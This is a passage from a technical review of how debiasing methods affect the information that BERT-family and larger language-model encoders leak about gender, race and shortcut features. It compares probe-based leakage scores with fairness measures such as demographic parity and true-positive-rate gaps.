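Subsampling fits the explanation well, since it made "!!" much harder to extract and left overlap about as easy to extract as before. PoE and DFL fit less well. PoE lowered compression for "!!" only slightly and DFL not at all, so a feature doesn't disappear merely because it no longer helps with the task. Even after subsampling, a linear probe found "!!" with 97.7% accuracy. The explanation also accounts better for overlap staying in the vectors than for its increase. Subsampling removes the correlation and barely changes compression for overlap, while PoE and DFL raise it, which suggests that the increase comes from giving the difficult examples extra weight. Detecting overlap reliably is useful to a model trained mostly on pairs where overlap misleads.

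A removal experiment supports the idea of necessity more directly. Joshi and colleagues ran INLP on vectors from encoders fine-tuned on subsampled data. By around 300 rounds, a linear probe could no longer detect overlap well, and task accuracy on the hardest group of pairs had dropped sharply, while removing "!!" had little effect on accuracy.

But a model can be robust without its shortcuts becoming easier to extract. In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) used the same probes on a method that works directly on the vectors. It pulls together the vectors of examples that share a label but not a shortcut, and pushes apart those that share a shortcut but not a label. On MNLI, compression for overlap was 3.29 after ordinary fine-tuning, 3.68 to 4.34 with three methods that reweight examples or adjust predictions, and 2.79 with theirs. For negation,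 the figures in the same order were 2.44, 2.47 to 2.70, and 1.88. Their model also did better than the three others on test sets where the shortcuts fail. A probe still detected overlap with 85% accuracy, more than Mendelson and Belinkov got from pre-trained BERT, so the method had not removed the shortcut.

Lyu and colleagues also found that confidence regularisation raised compression for overlap on SNLI from 4.39 to 5.20. The same combination was one of the four exceptions in the 2021 experiments, so those exceptions may have been due to the particular training set-up.

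### Gender after changes to the training data

Mendelson and Belinkov called their finding alarming for social bias, where people might expect debiasing to remove information. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov ran the corresponding experiment on Bias in Bios in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022). They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to predict professions, with ten seeds, using either the original biographies or one of three altered versions. Scrubbing deletes names and gendered words. Subsampling balances the number of men and women in each profession by discarding biographies, and oversampling does so by repeating them.

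They ran the linear probe on the test biographies, which the encoder had not seen in training, and balanced men and women within each profession. The probe therefore couldn't use profession to predict gender, which avoids a problem in the AdS comparison.

| Encoder | Compression, gender |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 5.61 |
| Pre-trained | 10.12 |
| Fine-tuned | 4.12 |
| Fine-tuned, oversampling | 8.52 |
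| Fine-tuned, subsampling | 3.57 |
| Fine-tuned, scrubbing | 1.70 |

All three methods seem to remove gender information when compared with the pre-trained encoder. But relative to the fine-tuned encoder, oversampling doubles the compression, scrubbing more than halves it, and subsampling makes no significant difference (the standard deviation over seeds is about 1.5). Orgad and colleagues suggest that oversampling makes the model more likely to learn correlations with gender because it repeats the few biographies of an underrepresented group. Repetition may also help the model memorise individuals, such as the few male nurses.

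Ordinary fine-tuning left a lot of gender information here. The probe's accuracy was 90.7% with unscrubbed biographies and 68.8% with scrubbed ones. In the AdS study, the gender probe scored only 62.3 on fine-tuned BERT. The encoders and metrics differ, but the 90.7% accuracy is another reason to doubt that fine-tuning on professions removes gender as thoroughly as the AdS results suggest.

Orgad and colleagues' analysis of the remaining cues suggests that they also scrubbed the biographies they probed. If so, some of the drop after scrubbing comes from words missing from the text rather than from a change in the encoder. The cues they found in scrubbed biographies included "husband" and "children" for women and "software" and "computer" for men. Among nurses alone, "midwife" still pointed to women and "emergency" to men.

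Their second task was to decide which person a pronoun refers to. Here z was the gender stereotypically linked to a profession, and the probe had to predict it from the profession word with the pronouns masked. Fine-tuning *raised* compression from 0.96 to 1.98. Adding copies of the training sentences with male entities replaced by female ones lowered it to 1.50, still above the pre-trained encoder's level. Replacing names with placeholders gave 2.07, slightly more than fine-tuning alone.

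In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues froze pre-trained RoBERTa and trained only a linear classifier on top. The correlation between a profession's TPR gap and its share of women was 0.84 with the original biographies and 0.16 with subsampled ones. The encoder was the same in both cases, so the bias in predictions fell while leakage stayed the same. The debiasing happened entirely in the classifier, so anyone who trains a new classifier on the original data loses it. When they fine-tuned the encoder on subsampled biographies, the correlation was 0.32, but it rose to 0.70 after they retrained the classifier on the original ones. With scrubbed biographies, retraining hardly changed the correlation, which went from 0.70 to 0.71.

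### A reweighting method that lowered leakage

In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) adapted DFL to gender and race, which gives the closest comparison with the 2021 result. In one version, a detector learns to predict the protected attribute z from h, and an example counts for less when the detector is confident and right. The other version, called BLIND, needs no z labels. Its detector predicts from h whether the main model will get the example right, on the theory that predictable success is a sign of a shortcut. Unlike an adversary's error, the detector's error is never passed back to the encoder, so neither version directly trains the encoder to remove z from h.

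They fine-tuned BERT on biographies and on DIAL tweets with a 70/30 skew between race and sentiment, then ran the same linear description-length probe. Compression fell as γ increased, for gender and race and with both detectors, although some values of γ broke the pattern. They plotted the trend but did not publish a table of values.

This is the opposite of what Mendelson and Belinkov found when they raised γ. Orgad and Belinkov suggest the results differ because the earlier study modelled the biased features explicitly, while their own used proxies. That can't be the whole reason, because the earlier study also included weak models that received no shortcut features, and the increase for overlap was largest with one of those.

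Whether a feature is necessary or irrelevant to the task predicts the difference better. A model can recognise a surgeon without information about the surgeon's gender, so an encoder that stops relying on gender loses nothing the task requires. Nobody has tested this explanation directly by running one method on both kinds of feature in the same dataset, and DFL's failure to hide "!!" is evidence against it.

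Poorer training could also contribute. High values of γ leave few examples with much weight, and Orgad and Belinkov report that training eventually collapses. On the tweets, where fine-tuning makes race easier to extract, an encoder that has learned less of the task should leak less anyway. That wouldn't explain the fall in leakage on biographies, where fine-tuning makes gender harder to extract, unless the encoder had deteriorated in general. Probing the same vectors for an unrelated property would show whether it had.

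### Debiasing before fine-tuning

Some methods debias a pre-trained encoder once, so that others can fine-tune it for whatever task they have. The usual three encoders are not enough to evaluate these methods, because fine-tuning could restore what debiasing removed. The comparison needs a fourth encoder, first debiased and then fine-tuned:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
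| **Not debiased** | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
| **Debiased** | Debiased | Debiased, then fine-tuned |

The left column gives the immediate effect of debiasing and the right column gives the part that lasts. With F for a probe's score on z, the lasting part is

$$F_{\text{debiased, then fine-tuned}} - F_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, compared three such methods on BERT-large and ALBERT-large, a related encoder. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) trains the encoder on text plus copies of it with the gendered words swapped. Context-debias retrains the encoder so that the vectors of words like "nurse" are orthogonal to those of words like "she". Sent-debias keeps the weights unchanged and projects a gender subspace out of the output.

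Their probe measures stereotypes, not the gender of a particular person. They trained it to separate the vectors of words that are female or male by definition, such as "woman" and "man", and applied it to words like "receptionist" and "engineer" in sentences with none of the defining words. Accuracy is the share of these words that the probe assigns to the stereotypical gender, ideally 50%. Confidence is the average distance of its probabilities from 0.5.

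| Encoder | Accuracy, BERT | Confidence, BERT | Accuracy, ALBERT | Confidence, ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 78% | 0.20 | 83% | 0.33 |
| CDA | 75% | 0.16 | 63% | 0.12 |
| Context-debias | 62% | 0.16 | 63% | 0.19 |
| Sent-debias | 76% | 0.02 | 82% | 0.02 |

Sent-debias nearly eliminates the probe's confidence but hardly affects its accuracy. The projection seems to have shrunk the difference between the groups without removing it, and a classifier with larger weights could probably use what is left. Sent-debias would look successful under a bias score based on the strength of the association.

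Tokpo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the encoders on biographies from 14 professions but did not probe them again, so there is no leakage score for the fourth encoder. They did collect indirect evidence by swapping the gendered words in the test biographies and recording how much the predicted probabilities changed. With BERT, the average change was 0.051 without debiasing, 0.051 with Context-debias and 0.047 with CDA. Swapping words can change a prediction only by changing the vector, so with these two methods gendered words still affected the vectors after fine-tuning, about as strongly as without debiasing. With Sent-debias the change was only 0.007, presumably because its projection stays in place after fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning can overwrite the weight changes made by the other two methods.

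Besides their fine-tuned encoders, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar probed debiased versions of BERT and RoBERTa for gender. The debiasing methods included CDA, higher dropout during training and orthogonal projection, their name for the method behind Context-debias. They applied CDA and dropout either throughout pre-training or in additional training afterwards. They call the additional training post-hoc, but it changes the encoder's weights, unlike the post-hoc erasure described earlier.

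In the last layer of BERT-large, compression for gender was 23.08 without debiasing, 20.34 after additional training with CDA and 11.98 with CDA throughout pre-training. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that only CDA during pre-training was effective. The reduction is still small in absolute terms. A compression of 11.98 means that a gender label takes about 0.08 bits to transmit given the vectors, compared with 0.04 without debiasing and 1 bit without the vectors. The encoder pre-trained with CDA also comes from a separate run, so other differences between the runs could explain some of the drop.

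For BERT-base, additional training with dropout raised compression from 23.47 to 24.63. The same encoder improved slightly on all three benchmarks used to check the debiasing, which measure whether a model prefers stereotypical wordings to others. A user who looked only at those benchmarks would have wrongly concluded that the encoder held less gender information.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned the ordinary encoders but not the debiased ones, so their experiments also lack results for encoders that are both debiased and fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on professions lowers gender compression by itself, so the difference between 23.08 and 11.98 could well vanish afterwards. It would be best to fine-tune the debiased encoders on two tasks, one that lowers leakage, such as professions, and one that raises it, such as sentiment on DIAL, because a low score on the first might come from fine-tuning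 alone.

### Which methods to judge by leakage

Whether a rise in leakage counts as a failure depends on what the method was supposed to change.

| What the method changes | Examples | Expected effect on leakage | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors, during task training | AdS, FaRM, Lyu and colleagues' method | Lower | Fine-tuned encoder |
| Finished vectors | INLP, Obliviator | Lower | The same vectors before erasure |
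| Words in the training text | Scrubbing, swapping gendered words | Often lower, but far from zero | Fine-tuned encoder |
| Weight or number of examples | Subsampling, oversampling, DFL, PoE | Could go either way | Fine-tuned encoder |
| The encoder, before fine-tuning | CDA, Context-debias | Modestly lower at first, unknown later | Pre-trained encoder, then fine-tuned encoder |

Leakage is a fair test of the first two rows, because those methods are meant to remove z from the vectors. It is also a fair test of the last row if the developers claim to have removed gender and someone probes the encoder again after fine-tuning. Scrubbing removes the most obvious evidence from the text, and a probe can show how much other evidence remains. But a score above chance doesn't mean the scrubbing went wrong.

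Methods that reweight or resample examples are meant to improve predictions, so they should be judged by their predictions on test data where the shortcut or the correlation with z no longer helps. If the encoder will be reused, its leakage is still worth reporting, because the next user may not have the classifier that corrected for gender and could train a new one on biographies in which most nurses are women.

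## Whether less leakage means fairer decisions

Many users debias an encoder because they want a classifier built on it to treat groups evenly. A probe instead measures how well someone could predict gender or race from the vectors, whether or not the profession or sentiment classifier uses that information. Researchers therefore also compare the classifier's predictions across groups, and the two results often conflict.

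### Two measures of uneven decisions

Write ŷ for the classifier's prediction and a and b for the two groups. The demographic parity gap (DP) compares how often the classifier gives each of the K labels to members of each group, whatever their true labels:

$$\mathrm{DP} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big| P(\hat y = k \mid a) - P(\hat y = k \mid b) \big|$$

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi sum the differences in this way. Akbari and colleagues average them over the K labels, so their values are K times smaller. With two labels, the average is the difference in how often the classifier predicts "happy", and the sum is twice that.

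The true-positive-rate gap (TPR gap) compares how often the classifier recognises members of a class in each group. Its root mean square (RMS) over the classes gives a single number:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_k = P(\hat y = k \mid y = k, a) - P(\hat y = k \mid y = k, b) \qquad \mathrm{Gap}_{\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \mathrm{Gap}_k^2}$$

For example, take 100 women, of whom 80 are nurses and 20 surgeons, and 100 men with the opposite numbers. Three classifiers give these results:

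| Classifier | Nurses recognised (women; men) | Surgeons recognised (women; men) | Accuracy | DP | RMS TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 80; 12 of 20 | 12 of 20; 72 of 80 | 84% | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| B | All | All | 100% | 1.2 | 0 |
| C | 50 of 80; 20 of 20 | 20 of 20; 50 of 80 | 70% | 0 | 0.375 |

Classifier B makes no mistakes, but its DP is as high as A's because the women and men have different professions. C predicts "nurse" for exactly half of each group, which brings DP to zero, but its TPR gap is the largest of the three.

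With two labels, a TPR gap of zero for both is equivalent to equalised odds, the fairness criterion that *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) concentrates on. Equalised odds means that predictions are independent of the group given the true label. With 28 professions, equal TPRs are not enough to guarantee this, because the classifier could still assign men and women to different wrong professions.

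### What independence guarantees

There is one firm link between leakage and decisions. Suppose the vector v is independent of z, and let S_k be the set of vectors that a classifier labels k. Then

$$P(\hat y = k \mid a) = P(v \in S_k \mid a) = P(v \in S_k \mid b) = P(\hat y = k \mid b)$$

for every label, so DP is zero. This holds for any classifier whose only input is v.

The proof does not cover the TPR gap. Classifier C's predictions are independent of gender, but a larger share of the women are nurses, so predicting "nurse" equally often for both groups means missing a larger share of the female nurses than of the male nurses. When y and z are correlated and there are two labels, the DP gap and both TPR gaps can all be zero only if the classifier's predictions are independent of y.

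Even with balanced data, a classifier whose predictions don't leak z can violate equalised odds. Elazar and Goldberg state that in their data, where every combination of y and z is equally common, a classifier with no leakage also satisfies equalised odds. But equalised odds requires predictions to be independent of z within each class y, which is a stronger condition than independence over the whole dataset. A sentiment classifier could be right about 90% of tweets in Standard American English and 70% of those in African-American English, for happy and sad tweets alike. It would predict "happy" for half of each group, so its predictions would reveal nothing about dialect, but both TPR gaps would be 0.2.

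The arithmetic is simple when both labels are equally common in each group. Let d be the difference between the groups in how often the classifier predicts "happy", and m the difference in its accuracy. The two TPR gaps are then m + d and m − d, so

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\mathrm{RMS}}^2 = d^2 + m^2$$

Making the vectors independent of z forces d to zero but does not limit m. Every classifier is guaranteed equal TPRs only if the vectors are independent of z within each target class, for example among nurses. An evaluator can test this by training a separate gender probe for each profession.

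Removing only part of the information guarantees much less. Let A* be the balanced accuracy of the best possible probe for z, meaning its average accuracy on the two groups. Then for any classifier on the same vectors,

$$A^* \ge \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{DP}}{4} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathrm{DP} \le 4A^* - 2$$

This follows because the prediction is a function of the vector, so guessing the group from the prediction is one possible probe. A balanced accuracy of 60% would still allow a DP of 0.4, which for two labels is a 20-point difference between the groups in how often the classifier predicts "happy". In practice, probing can't establish even this limit, because real probes only give a lower bound on A*.

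The inequality is more useful in the other direction. If DP is high, the vectors must leak, whatever the probe found.

### Decisions from the three encoders

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report both measures for the encoders whose leakage and task scores appeared earlier. Each cell gives DP, then the RMS TPR gap.

| Task, z | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | AdS | FaRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL sentiment, race | 0.41; 0.20 | 0.30; 0.14 | 0.43; 0.21 | 0.26; 0.14 |
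| DIAL mention, race | 0.20; 0.10 | 0.06; 0.03 | 0.06; 0.03 | 0.06; 0.03 |
| PAN16 mention, gender | 0.11; 0.056 | 0.04; 0.007 | 0.04; 0.007 | 0.04; 0.007 |
| PAN16 mention, age | 0.14; 0.078 | 0.04; 0.006 | 0.04; 0.004 | 0.03; 0.008 |
| Biographies, gender | 0.43; 0.169 | 0.46; 0.001 | 0.45; 0.003 | 0.42; 0.002 |

On DIAL sentiment, race was harder for the probe to predict from the AdS encoder than from the fine-tuned encoder, but the gap between the two groups in how often the classifier predicted "happy" rose from 15 points to 21.5. The pre-trained encoder's gap was 20.5. Lower task performance alone doesn't explain the increase, because FaRM has about the same sentiment score as AdS and the smallest gap reported for this task. The study doesn't report how much these figures vary across random seeds, so another training run of AdS might produce a smaller gap.

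The DP of AdS shows that its vectors leak race, which the probe's F1 did not establish. With a DP of 0.43, someone who saw only the sentiment predictions could guess race with a balanced accuracy of 60.8%. FaRM's vectors also leak race. Their DP of 0.26 implies a balanced accuracy of at least 56.5%, although the probe's F1 was within 0.2 points of its baseline.

An attribute can be present in an encoder's vectors without having much influence on the classifier's decisions. On DIAL mention, race was very easy to predict from the fine-tuned encoder's vectors, but the classifier predicted "mention" at nearly the same rate for both groups, so debiasing had almost no room to make the decisions fairer. FaRM removed almost all the leakage that a simple probe could detect and left both fairness measures unchanged.

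The skewed DeepMoji tweets give a similar result. When 60% of the happy training tweets were in African-American English, a probe predicted race from FaRM's vectors with 69.9% accuracy, and DP was 0.10. At 80%, the probe's accuracy fell to 52.1%, but DP rose to 0.22. Guessing race from only the yes-or-no prediction for each tweet would then be 55.5% accurate, which is better than the probe did with the full vectors.

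### The nearly closed gap on Biographies

Fine-tuning alone reduced the TPR gap on Biographies from 0.169 to 0.001, which left almost no gap for debiasing to reduce. The gap is this small because the fine-tuned classifier's profession F1 is 99.9, which is suspiciously high. A classifier that makes almost no mistakes can't make many more of them on women than on men. Its DP stays high because, like classifier B, it reproduces the real differences between the men's and women's professions.

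Orgad and colleagues found a much smaller effect with RoBERTa. Fine-tuning raised profession accuracy from 82.4% to 86.1%. It lowered the sum of the TPR gaps over 28 professions from 3.09 to 2.39, so the average gap fell from 11 points to 8.5. If the 99.9 score arose because the encoder had already seen the test biographies, the gap closed for the same reason.

The DP differences between the last three encoders on Biographies are also hard to interpret. If each classifier is right 99.9% of the time on the same test set, its predictions nearly match the true professions, so all three DP values should agree to within about 0.01. They range from 0.42 to 0.46, so they probably come from different biographies or a different calculation. FaRM's lower value therefore isn't good evidence of fairer decisions.

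The same paper's results for frozen BERT have a larger problem. The paper reports a DP of 1.68 before erasure, 1.50 after INLP and 0.14 after FaRM. But if the true professions differ by about 0.46 between groups, a classifier with 80.9% accuracy can't have a DP above about 1.3. Akbari and colleagues' figure for frozen BERT, summed over the professions, is 0.57. The large improvement reported for FaRM therefore needs checking.

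The TPR gaps in these results are more plausible, and they are barely related to leakage. INLP lowered the gap from 0.171 to 0.096, although a nonlinear probe could still recover gender almost fully. FaRM removed most of that leakage but lowered the gap only slightly further, to 0.079, and it reduced profession accuracy much more than INLP did.

### Cases where erasure narrowed the gaps

Obliviator's results are more encouraging. Akbari and colleagues measured fairness at several stages of erasure on the DeepMoji tweets. Both gaps fell sharply in the 80% setting, which is the most skewed. DP here is the average over the two labels, so it equals d in the formula above. The last column is m, which we calculated from the two gaps, assuming that the test tweets are balanced.

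| Race accuracy | Sentiment accuracy | DP | RMS TPR gap | Difference in accuracy between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 72.4% | 0.375 | 0.382 | 7 points |
| 75% | 70.4% | 0.229 | 0.235 | 5 points |
| 65% | 64.1% | 0.020 | 0.092 | 9 points |
| 55% | 57.8% | 0.067 | 0.092 | 6 points |

Before erasure, nearly all the unevenness came from the classifier predicting "happy" much more often for one group. Erasure removed most of that difference. But the classifier remained several points more accurate for one group throughout, and independence from race doesn't control this accuracy gap.

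The last stage of erasure, which lowered race accuracy from 65% to 55%, didn't make the classifier fairer. The TPR gap didn't change, DP rose slightly, and sentiment accuracy fell by 6.2 points. Stopping at 65% would therefore have been better for fair sentiment predictions, though hiding race from other people would have required further erasure.

Obliviator also narrowed the gaps on frozen vectors from larger datasets. These DP values are averages over the labels too.

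| Data and encoder | DP, before → after | RMS TPR gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL mention | 0.219 → 0.006 | 0.211 → 0.042 |
| Biographies, BERT | 0.0204 → 0.0147 | 0.157 → 0.046 |
| Biographies, DeepSeek | 0.0205 → 0.0120 | 0.152 → 0.066 |

On DIAL mention, the classifier's preference for one label in one group almost disappeared. On Biographies, BERT's TPR gap fell by 70%, but its DP fell by only 28%. BERT's remaining DP, summed over 28 professions, is 0.41, so the predicted professions alone identify gender with a balanced accuracy of about 60%. BERT's debiased vectors were therefore not independent of gender. DeepSeek ended with a lower DP than BERT but a higher TPR gap, so which encoder looks fairer depends on the measure.

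Mean projection, a much simpler method, also reduced the TPR gap. It removes the direction between the average vectors of two groups. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. For the biographies, they computed one direction per profession, between the average vectors for its men and its women, and compared the result with 300 rounds of INLP on BERT vectors.

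| BERT vectors | Profession accuracy | RMS TPR gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 74.7% | 0.153 | 0.852 |
| INLP | 74.7% | 0.065 | 0.353 |
| Mean projection | 75.2% | 0.087 | 0.395 |

The gap fell by 58% with INLP and 43% with mean projection. The paper's text gives 64% and 52%, which are reductions from the gap of 0.182 for word-count vectors. Neither method reduced profession accuracy.

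Both methods protect only against linear probes. In a separate test on word vectors, a small neural network still identified gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and 81.6% after mean projection. The TPR gap can shrink anyway because the profession classifier is linear, so it can't easily use information that only a nonlinear model can extract. For a fixed linear classifier, linear erasure may be enough for fairness. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also computed the directions within professions, which may help because the TPR gap compares men and women within the same profession.

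### Leakage and the next classifier

Leakage might still predict fairness on average across many models. Orgad and colleagues tested this with the RoBERTa models they had fine-tuned on original, scrubbed, subsampled and oversampled biographies. They related each model's compression for gender, which is higher when gender is easier to extract, to several fairness measures. They then froze the encoders, trained new classification layers on the original biographies and repeated the comparison.

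They report R², the share of variation in a fairness measure that a linear regression on compression explains. Separation extends the TPR gap by comparing the whole distribution of predictions within each true class. Sufficiency compares true labels among people who received the same prediction.

| Fairness measure | Professions, before → after retraining | Coreference, before → after retraining |
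|---|---|---|
| TPR gaps, summed | 0.05 → 0.45 | 0.82 → 0.75 |
| Independence (similar to DP) | 0.25 → 0.38 | 0.78 → 0.73 |
| Separation | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.84 → 0.78 |
| Sufficiency | 0.20 → 0.57 | 0.83 → 0.75 |
| False-positive-rate gaps, summed | 0.35 → 0.05 | 0.84 → 0.77 |

For professions, compression explained almost none of the variation in the original classifiers' TPR gaps, but nearly half of it after the classifiers were retrained.

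| Training data for the encoder | Compression, gender | Summed TPR gaps, original classifier | Summed TPR gaps, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 2.02 | 1.99 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Unchanged | 4.12 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 2.15 | 2.59 |

The original classifiers had learned from different data, and one of them had learned from subsampled data to make relatively even predictions from vectors that still encoded gender. When every classifier was trained on the same skewed biographies, the TPR gaps fell in the same order as the compression scores. Leakage therefore predicted the decisions of a replacement classifier better than those of the classifier in use, which it predicted poorly.

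The high R² values for coreference, the task of deciding whom a pronoun refers to, mostly reflect a single comparison between models trained with and without gender-swapped copies of the sentences. Models trained with the copies cluster at a compression of about 1.5 with small gaps, while the others cluster at about 2 with large gaps. A straight line fits two clusters well, so an R² of 0.8 is less impressive here than it looks.

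The pattern for professions was also weaker with DeBERTa, another encoder in the BERT family. R² for the summed TPR gaps rose from 0 to only 0.20. Compression still did better than CEAT, a measure of how close gendered names are to words about career and family. CEAT explained at most 8% of the variation in any fairness measure for RoBERTa on professions.

### Reading an attribute and responding to it

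A classifier can also differ from an equally accurate one in how much it relies on gender. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a minimal example. Let T be 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, N be 1 for men and 0 for women, and compare two scores:

$$s_1 = T \qquad s_2 = T + 0.5N$$

Every surgeon scores at least 1 and every nurse at most 0.5 on either score, so both scores separate the professions perfectly and no measure of accuracy can distinguish them. But only s₂ changes when the person's gender changes and the profession stays the same.

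Klein then measured this on biographies of surgeons and nurses. The classifiers were linear probes that predicted profession from vectors at seven depths of two frozen language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the training data, 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women, close to the natural shares of 85% and 91%. Another language model rewrote the test biographies by swapping pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. Two judge models compared the texts and accepted 93% of the 1,561 edits as changing gender but not profession.

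Nearly all the probes ranked surgeons above nurses almost perfectly. On Qwen, 65 of 70 were statistically equivalent to the best one. But among those 65, swapping the gender moved the profession score by 9% to 42% of the average distance between surgeons' and nurses' scores. On Gemma, the range was 11% to 33%. Such a shift can change the predicted profession for someone near the boundary.

Most of this reliance came from the training data. When the probes learned from data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the most accurate ones shifted by at most 8% on average. Removing the gender direction within each profession also reduced the shift, even with the skewed data. On Qwen, the shift fell from 22% to 7% without a measurable loss of accuracy.

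A fairness measure can improve while gender leakage stays the same, because leakage depends on the vectors, whereas the shift also depends on the weights that a particular classifier gives them. Klein tested only linear probes on two professions, but one might expect accuracy to be most informative under those conditions.

The distinction applies to the gender probe too. If the data has equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, each with their natural gender shares, a gender probe could be right 88% of the time by recognising only the profession. Running it on the gender-swapped biographies would show whether its predictions depend on the pronouns or the profession.

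### What to report for each encoder

For a fair comparison, the same type of classifier should be trained for y on vectors from each encoder, and its predictions scored on the same test texts as the probes. These measures would then complement the leakage scores:

| Measure | Reason to report it |
|---|---|
| TPR for each class and group, with the RMS gap | Shows who bears the classifier's mistakes |
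| DP, with its formula and the value for the true labels | Shows how far the predictions differ between groups, and how much of that the true labels account for |
| Accuracy for each group | Reveals differences that independence from z can't remove |
| Leakage from the classifier's output scores | Shows how much of the attribute reaches the output |
| The same gaps after retraining the classifier on the original data | Shows what the next user may get |
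| Change in predictions after swapping gendered words | Tests whether the classifier responds to gender |

The RMS TPR gap needs a baseline because chance differences in small classes can't cancel out once they are squared. If a classifier is expected to recognise 70% of both the men and the women in a profession, and the test set has 300 men and 50 women from it, the measured gap has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Shuffling the gender labels within each profession and recomputing the RMS gap shows what value to expect from a classifier that treats both groups alike.

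*Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021) comes close to this kind of report. It gives accuracy, the TPR gap, and linear leakage from both the last hidden layer and the output scores. It also combines them into one trade-off score, weighting accuracy by one half, the TPR gap by one quarter and each kind of leakage by one eighth. A single score makes methods easy to rank, but it can hide the result that matters most to a user. On DIAL sentiment, for example, the lower leakage of AdS would partly offset its larger TPR gap in that score.
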